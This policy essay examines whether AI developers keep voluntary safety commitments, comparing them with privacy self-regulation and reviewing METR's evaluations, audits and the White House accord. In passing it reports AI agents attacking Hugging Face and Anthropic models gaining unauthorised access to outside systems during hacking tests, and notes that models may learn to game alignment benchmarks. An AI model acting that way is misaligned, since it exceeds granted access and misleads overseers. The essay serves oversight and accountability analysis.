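So far there is little evidence that SB 53 caused developers to weaken their frameworks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses about competitors in February and April 2025, months before California enacted the law. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but it mainly cited competition. Legal risk may have influenced these decisions, but the companies had other strong reasons to weaken their commitments.

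OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, which the Midas Project could not find in the Preparedness Framework, so regulation may have led OpenAI to promise more. But the web page that introduces the document, also titled *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes it as applying "relevant parts" of the company's approach to "specific regulatory obligations". The broader Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt development of a Critical model, remains a separate document. Neither the attorney general nor a court appears to have settled whether SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the newer framework. If it does, the company can choose which of its promises become legally binding.

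On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The change would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it.

The request may have been partly self-interested. Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules would be harder for smaller developers to afford and could protect OpenAI from competition, but that the protections might also be necessary. A developer already paying for better monitoring has good reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. A law that binds every developer also makes it harder for any of them to use a less careful rival as an excuse for lowering its own standards.

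## What outside reviewers can verify at AI companies

A court, a regulator or the company itself can enforce a safety promise only after someone finds out whether the company kept it. Anyone can see that a company missed a publication deadline, but checking whether it has stopped training a model requires access to its computers.

The table sorts six kinds of promise found in safety frameworks, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

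| Promise | What an outsider can establish without special access | Access a proper check needs | What could still escape the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or report | Whether the document exists, when it appeared and how its wording changed | None | Whether the company follows it |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | What results the company reports, and how the released model performs on similar tests | The model before release, a version that seldom refuses, and the company's test records | Abilities that the tests fail to draw out |
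| Apply a safeguard to a released model | Whether the public product blocks the requests a tester tries | Records of which users and requests the safeguard covers | Attacks nobody has tried |
| Secure model weights | Little, unless a theft becomes public | Security systems, staff, and permission to attempt a break-in | Thefts that left no trace |
| Restrict internal use | Almost nothing | Monitoring systems, AI agents' permissions, activity logs and staff | Activity missing from the logs |
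| Pause development | What the company announces, and whether it releases a model | Continuous access to records of training runs and computing use | Work that the company relabels or moves elsewhere |

Anybody with an account can test a released model's safeguards by sending it a dangerous request, but the test covers only that account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Customers could not have seen this gap, and the public learned of it from Anthropic's own risk report. It qualifies the company's record on Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic put the classifiers on its public product as promised, but they did not cover everyone who used its models. Whether the gap was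 a breach depends on whether the policy covered contractors.

Companies' internal use of AI models is harder to check, and safeguards there may be weaker. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Sometimes a company may not have made a firm promise that reviewers could check. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's second framework, written to supplement its main policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

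To verify a pause, a reviewer must establish that the paused work is not happening anywhere in the company. Almost all public information about OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 comes from OpenAI. Training runs have no public log like the ones that list web certificates.

### Tests before release

Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, which lets them send requests to a model and read its answers without seeing the systems around it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

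In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Developers need such a limit for a safety framework because they have to show that a model has not crossed a threshold. METR concluded from the available evidence, including a little from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

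METR depended even more on the company when it assessed Mythos 5.1 that September. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR (2026), which was not paid for the work, also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. An evaluator in this position can notice inconsistencies in a company's evidence but will have trouble finding out what the company left out.

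### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, the largest study of what happens after an outside evaluation. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

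| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate documented response | 154 (86.0%) |

The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific mitigation and explicitly linked it to the finding. The mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had such a response. The researchers also documented effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

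The 86% may include findings that companies considered or acted on. A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it, because describing the fix would help attackers or admitting the problem would help someone suing it. It may have announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, or replaced the model. It may also have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the evaluator had made a mistake.

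The share of findings with a documented response depends on how often companies acted on findings and how often they documented those actions. If companies acted on 70% of the findings but publicly credited the evaluator in only 20% of those cases, the documented share would be 14%. It would also be 14% if they acted on only 14% of the findings and documented every response. Readers cannot tell from the study which of these happened. A documented response also doesn't prove that the problem went away, because the definition does not require anyone to retest the model.

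The Belfer Center study is therefore better evidence about what outsiders can verify than about what companies did. The public usually cannot tell whether companies acted on a finding, even one that could matter under their own frameworks. As with the emissions targets, missing information leaves the true failure rate uncertain. Unlike the White House scorecard, the study starts from specific problems that outsiders had found.

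### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some companies now let outsiders review their reasoning about risk as well as test their models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if Anthropic was wrong.

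METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The review, which METR called "relatively lightweight", relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact anything in the review, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions.

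METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

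This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because a model's limited abilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, while good safeguards might continue to work. METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and a reviewer would agree in 95% of cases where it is low but also in 70% of cases where it is higher. The reviewer's agreement should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 84%. If the reviewer would wrongly agree in just 10% of the higher-risk cases, agreement would raise it to about 97%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer's ability to detect trouble matters as much as the verdict.

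METR has not always agreed with Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. METR (2026) later published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that another outside test, in March 2026, found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

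### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot properly assess internal safeguards from documents and API tests alone. They propose embedded assessments, in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with access similar to that of employees doing similar work. Evaluators would have access to live systems, staff and records, and the developer would have to explain any request it refused. Nuclear power, banking and food production already have onsite inspections.

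Reviewers who work on site may still not get enough access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

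Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can help a company find problems it had overlooked. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had reached the real internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic might not have found this incident without METR's request. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

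On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

With greater access, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a judgement that testing from outside could not have supported as well. METR did not find that Anthropic had missed the threshold, and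 it wrote that much of the evidence had several reasonable interpretations.

Even with access to a company's systems, reviewers cannot verify a promise that is too vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that a reviewer could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a company ran a promised test without knowing whether passing it is evidence of safety.

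### The White House accord

Outside review became part of a joint promise on September 29, 2026, when leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes the layers:

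1. Internal controls track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check its alignment and stop it from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team manages those controls.
3. An external auditor verifies that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reviews the auditor's reports and supervises any repairs.

Outsiders could fairly easily confirm that a company has set up a committee or hired an auditor, but they could not confirm that the controls work unless the auditor's report were public and detailed. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators", which lets companies choose between an auditor, who checks a company against a standard, and an evaluator, who may only measure what a model can do.

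President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Asked about misuse of AI models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act, but did not name the FTC. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. The text of the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

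Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's new access two weeks later, though Amodei had promised before signing it to host embedded evaluators. METR's November work is the closest thing to an audit at Anthropic since the accord, but it covers the risks from automated research, not whether Anthropic has put all four layers in place.

### Required audits and proposed standards

Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to retain an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the relevant section of the law. Among other things, that section requires the developer to publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The audit requirement begins in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

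An annual audit should make it harder for a developer to let a promise lapse unnoticed. But an auditor who checks only compliance may have nothing to report if the framework itself is weak, a problem the FTC's privacy assessors also faced. A year is also a long time in AI development. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

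Auditors will need agreed standards, because "audited" could otherwise describe anything from a few days of API tests to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the grade to judge how much confidence to place in an audit. Public reporting is inconsistent, and system cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. The startup AIUC released a separate audit standard in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American corporations.

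*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested the body, which would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and federal law generally requires them to belong. A voluntary AI body without such powers would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, which could not make its worst members improve.

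Congress could grant some of that power. In September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to host outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI suggested instead that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them. Developers would also be reluctant to show competitors an unreleased model.

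Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wanted measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the problems.

### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the result

Developers still run most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that 68% were internal. The same small group of organisations ran the outside evaluations across developers. Some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding.

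Philanthropic funding avoids the most direct conflict of interest, which arises when clients pay the reviewer, as they do with TRUSTe. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

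METR's criticism of both risk reports suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic chose its evaluators and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Illinois's law will require developers to have an auditor, but the word "retain" suggests that they will still choose and pay the auditor, much as companies under FTC orders hired their own assessors.

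The public may see only part of what a reviewer learns, particularly when the reviewer has learned a lot. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's lightweight October review, but for the more detailed work in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

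The terms of the November work limited the harm from redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had redacted something, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, readers of the redacted assessments of Facebook's privacy programme could not tell what the assessor had tested.

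Companies had less control over publication in an earlier pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve what METR published. The companies had volunteered, though, and METR did not design the exercise to hold them robustly to account.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that an oversight body designate and supervise private verifiers and receive their full reports, including the confidential parts. Businesses using the model would receive the findings relevant to them. If a verifier found a fault, the developer would have to document its response, and the verifier would retest the system to check whether the correction worked and whether it had caused new problems.

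## How far the privacy record carries over to AI safety

Better verification would help people judge future promises. For the promises AI developers have already made, many critics rely on the privacy record instead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies broke, weakened or abandoned many of their voluntary promises about personal data.
2. They did so because it paid, and because outsiders could seldom catch or punish them.
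3. AI developers have much the same incentives and face much the same lack of oversight.
4. So AI safety promises will fail in much the same way unless the law backs them.

The evidence supports the claim about what companies did, though many of the mismatches in apps were careless rather than deliberate. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI developers are in the same position as those companies.

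There is no reason to expect AI promises to fail as often as privacy promises did. About 15% of the Android apps whose policies denied some data practice went on to do it. At that rate, about three of the 20 companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul would have missed the deadline, but six to eight did. This does not show that AI developers are twice as unreliable, because the app developers had promised not to do something, while the Seoul signatories had promised to write a document.

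### The critics

Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, recalled in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023) that the FTC voted 3–2 in 2000 to ask Congress for a privacy law. Less than 18 months later, the agency dropped the request, citing the industry's progress in regulating itself. It asked again in 2012, but Congress had still not passed such a law when Levine spoke. Levine called the decision to rely on self-regulation a grave mistake and did not want the FTC to repeat it with AI.

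Much of Levine's evidence concerns the results of self-regulation: routine surveillance, fraud on social media, and a feeling among eight in ten American adults surveyed that they had little or no control over how companies used their data. These results do not show that companies broke their promises, because a company can track people's visits to a fertility clinic and still comply with a privacy policy that allows it. Likewise, an AI developer could follow a weak safety framework and still cause a disaster.

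Linda Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, predicted breaches more directly. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) called the White House commitments a "handshake agreement" that profit-seeking companies would very probably break without outside enforcement. Griffin bases the prediction on decades of companies ignoring rules they wrote for themselves, but gives no failure rate and few examples. Mozilla also competes with several signatories.

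In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues expect companies to promise to "avoid the practices that aren't in their business model" and to say nothing about dubious practices that make money. Their argument leads to a different forecast, that companies will keep most of their promises because keeping them costs nothing. The AI record doesn't quite fit this forecast either. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to stop developing their main product, the core of their business, in some circumstances. Anthropic later withdrew its promise, which suggests that companies sometimes make expensive promises but find them hard to keep.

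### Promises and the threat of law

Levine also claims that privacy self-regulation sped up after the FTC called for legislation and collapsed after the FTC stopped calling for it, a claim about timing that can be tested against the AI record. Levine relies on a book by Chris Hoofnagle that cites Gellman and Dixon's history of the privacy programmes, so the claim does not independently confirm their account.

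AI promises have followed a similar course. Companies made the White House and Seoul commitments in 2023 and 2024, when governments were considering strict rules and OpenAI was advocating licences for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government later turned against state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their frameworks between February 2025 and February 2026. Six companies signed the White House accord after the security incidents of summer 2026 revived demands for regulation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, since President Trump still opposes federal legislation.

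This fits Levine's account, but it is a single cycle with several other possible causes. Competition was increasing, and models were approaching the thresholds that would have made the promises burdensome. The threat of law also remained, because California passed SB 53 in 2025 and the European Union's rules came into force in stages.

### The case for expecting better

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford, an AI policy writer and forecaster, defends voluntary promises as a stage in making good law. He argues that legislators struggle to write rules for risks that nobody yet understands well, and that companies can try out safety practices first. The practices that work become common in the industry, and legislators can then make them compulsory. Aviation safety developed this way over several decades.

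There is some evidence that voluntary AI safety commitments can influence other companies and lawmakers. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such documents. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but the order of events supports its claim. Still, a promise can inspire a good law without being kept. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after California's law took effect.

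Privacy also moved from a voluntary measure to a binding one at least once, though slowly. Do Not Track was a browser signal that websites could ignore. California imposed its first penalty over the signal's legally binding successor thirteen years later. Wildeford concedes that there may not be that much time with AI and concludes that binding rules will probably have to come sooner than usual.

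Voluntary practice may also matter in court before anyone passes a law. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often consider what similar companies do. If nine of ten developers isolate their hacking tests from the internet, the tenth will struggle to defend itself when an attack escapes from a test it didn't isolate. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* notes that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts, although the organisation runs self-regulatory programmes and has an interest in promoting them. This protection weakens if all ten developers relax their standards together, because an injured person will then find it harder to show that any one of them was careless.

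Another objection is that privacy is the wrong reference class. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups helped improve safety. These industries resemble AI in that an accident can ruin the company that causes it. But the researchers chose them partly because their industry groups had been important to safety, so the two cases cannot show how often such groups succeed. Both industries also have powerful regulators.

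The two sides are closer on the need for law than they first appear. Levine accepts that self-regulation can work if it has clear goals and an independent enforcer with legal authority behind it, and Wildeford concedes that voluntary promises will need to become law. They differ more over how much to rely on the promises until then.

### The two fields compared

Five conditions affect whether a company keeps a promise: the gain from breaking it, the chance of detection, the penalty, the precision of the wording and the difficulty of revising it.

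#### Gain from breach

An app developer that breaks a privacy promise may earn slightly more from advertising every day. An AI developer saves almost nothing by publishing a report late, but it can save a great deal by refusing to pause. If a developer with annual sales of $20 billion expects a new model to raise them by a tenth, each week of delay costs it about $38 million in sales, not counting any customers it loses to a rival that did not wait.

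An AI developer could itself be harmed by the disaster its promise is meant to prevent, whereas a leak of personal data mostly harms users. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, had better results on accidents than on pollution, which suggests that a company's own exposure to harm affects how well it keeps its promises.

The prospect of being harmed by its own disaster may not be enough to make a developer keep its safety commitments. Suppose an early release would earn a company worth $100 billion another $500 million, but add a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The release looks profitable to the company because its expected loss is only $100 million, but everyone else's expected loss is $1 billion.

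Smaller incidents may deter even less. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimate OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The resulting research delays probably cost much more.

#### Detection

Only about a dozen AI developers have safety frameworks, and journalists, watchdogs and rival companies read each new version. Millions of apps have privacy policies that hardly anybody reads. An AI developer that openly breaks a promise is therefore much more likely to be criticized for it than an app developer is.

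Employees may also expose a breach. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy and shares unredacted risk reports with employees who have regular clearance. Many safety researchers care about these promises for their own sake, and some have resigned and complained publicly. But employees who notice a problem don't necessarily have the power to fix it. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Duball, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company ignored them.

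Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside an AI company before a release. Even a government review may not make this visible to the public. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. While the framework is confidential, the public cannot tell what developers have agreed to let the government check, or whether they cooperate.

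Harm can also occur before anyone detects it. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Privacy regulators have usually acted late too, but Facebook's users were still there when the FTC reached its settlement. Wildeford compares AI with the collapse of a Pennsylvania dam in 1911, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. No such law could have followed if the collapse had killed everyone on Earth.

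#### Penalty

Privacy penalties were small or absent for years, but some have since become very large. No AI developer is known to have paid a penalty for breaking a safety promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) stated that no institution could compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. That claim became too strong in August, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict sales of general-purpose models. Duball reports that Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". AI developers therefore face a real threat of punishment, though its size and likelihood are still unknown.

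#### Precision

Privacy policies and safety frameworks are both full of vague wording, but with AI the facts themselves can also be uncertain. An investigator with Facebook's records could have established which apps received a user's data. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not establish whether they had crossed its biological weapons threshold, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". At present, the developer usually decides what to do in that zone.

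#### Cost of revision

The FTC's rule on retroactive changes makes it harder for companies to escape an old privacy policy, but AI developers face no such rule when they rewrite a safety framework. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. Wildeford recounts that Google said in 2018 it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

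Public attention makes such changes more embarrassing for a famous AI company than for an obscure app developer, but Anthropic was evidently willing to accept the embarrassment in February 2026. Other developers may now find it easier to do the same, as Williams and Freund fear.

Overall, AI developers have less reason than app developers to break promises that are easy to keep and that everyone can check, but more to gain from breaking demanding ones. They can usually avoid openly breaking a demanding promise by rewriting it.

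### Do companies carry their records with them?

If some companies are better than others at keeping their word, those with good privacy records should also have done well on the White House commitments. Five signatories have handled consumers' data long enough for this comparison. The table lists their main FTC privacy cases beside the scores Wang and colleagues gave them for publicly documented compliance.

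| Company | Main FTC privacy cases | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2011 order over Buzz; $22.5 million in 2012 over Safari cookies; $170 million in 2019, shared with New York, over children's data on YouTube | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 2002 order over claims about its Passport sign-in service; $20 million in 2023 over children's data on Xbox | 73.3% |
| Amazon | $25 million in 2023 over Alexa voice recordings; $5.8 million in 2023 over its Ring cameras | 66.7% |
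| Meta | 2012 order; $5 billion in 2019 for violating it; further allegations in 2023, still unresolved | 66.7% |
| Apple | No comparable privacy order | 13.3% |

The pattern is almost the opposite of what was expected. Apple has the cleanest FTC record and by far the lowest score, while Google has three cases and the highest score. The other four companies' scores differ little. Google and Meta are ten percentage points apart, or three indicators out of 30.

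Five companies provide little evidence of whether privacy records predict AI scores. If the two were unrelated, the company with the cleanest privacy record would still have the lowest AI score one time in five. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, was 19.5 points among all 16 signatories. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 32 companies, twice as many as signed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points between 16 companies with good privacy records and 16 with bad ones.

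FTC cases are also a poor measure of how trustworthy a company is. The agency chooses its targets, and some of these cases concerned the children's privacy law rather than broken promises. A company that collects more data also has more opportunities to run afoul of the FTC. Companies under FTC orders have to document their privacy programmes, which may help them produce the kind of documents that earn points for AI safety.

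#### Apple's low score

Apple's score of 13.3% counts against the idea that companies that keep their privacy promises will also keep their AI safety commitments. Apple advertises its respect for privacy and built Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders could check some of its claims. Yet it was the only one of the 16 signatories that did not report inappropriate uses of its model. It was also the only company with audio or visual models to score zero for marking AI-generated content.

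Apple's late start may partly explain its result, because it signed a year after the other four and had only five months to publish evidence. Later signatories generally did worse. The eight companies that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, while the seven that joined that July averaged 69.0%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The commitments may also have suited Apple's business less well.

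A defender of the theory could also object that the scores measure disclosure, and that Apple is secretive and may do more than it publishes, so its 13.3% does not show that it broke its word. This is a fair objection, but by the same reasoning, Google's 76.7% does not show that Google kept its word.

Apple may simply put more effort into promises that help sell its products. Privacy helps sell iPhones, while a report on the limits of Apple's AI models probably doesn't. If so, a forecaster should ask how well a promise fits the company's business before asking how the company behaved in another field. A company's record may still help predict its behavior within the same field. Short and Toffel found, using far more than five cases, that industrial facilities with poor environmental records were less likely to follow through on environmental promises.

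### Predictions by type of promise

Comparing types of promise is more useful than comparing companies. The forecasts below cover frontier developers through the end of 2028. The percentages are judgements of how likely each forecast is to be right, not calculated from a base rate.

| Promise | Forecast | Privacy precedent | AI evidence so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Developers publish most of the documents they promise, though some are late or thin | Privacy policies spread to virtually all popular websites by 2001 | 12 to 14 of 20 Seoul signatories published a framework or something close to one | High (90%) |
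| Test | Developers run most promised tests but interpret narrowly what a worrying result requires | TRUSTe skipped about a tenth of its annual reviews | Anthropic finished one round three days late; OpenAI disputed what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex | Moderate (70%) |
| Restrict | Limits on public products mostly hold, and most known failures involve staff, contractors, partners or internal agents | Facebook let friends' apps and phone makers collect data that users thought they had restricted | Anthropic's biological weapons filters protected its public product but missed contractors' chats | Moderate (70%) |
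| Pause | No developer halts work on its leading models for more than three months solely to keep its own promise | Weak, because privacy promises seldom required a company to stop making its main product | Four developers weakened promises to pause; OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an attack | High (85%) |

The privacy precedent applies best to promises to publish safety documents, because these are easy to produce and anyone can check whether they exist. State law now gives AI companies another reason to publish them. The precedent gives less reason for confidence in their contents, since many app privacy policies described data sharing so broadly that they ruled out almost nothing.

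The privacy record would not have predicted how AI developers handled uncertain test results. The developers of Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra were unsure whether their models had crossed a threshold but treated them as though they might have. They allowed themselves more discretion in deciding which safeguards had to follow. A forecaster should therefore worry less about developers hiding a bad result and more about how they respond to it. However, these are only three cases, and outsiders would probably not know about a result that a developer had successfully hidden.

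Restrictions on public products should hold fairly well because customers, researchers and attackers test them constantly. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as it had announced before the release. Internal controls get less outside attention. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs in which models could use tools. It has since extended its monitoring and expects staff to stop a suspicious run if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. If these measures work, internal failures should become rarer, which is one reason for only moderate confidence in this forecast.

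The forecast about pauses rests mainly on what a company would lose by stopping, the ease of rewriting the promise and the retreats that have already happened, and owes little to the privacy record. Some observers are more pessimistic. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that this is a little too cynical about the industry. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as what the company had always said it would do, Axios reported. Anthropic paused some training without having promised to.

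But these pauses were short or partial, and they followed an attack that had already embarrassed the industry. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on its customer products throughout. A harder test would be a developer finding a dangerous ability before any public incident, while its rivals kept building. If the developer then stopped for months because its framework required it, that would be strong evidence against this forecast.
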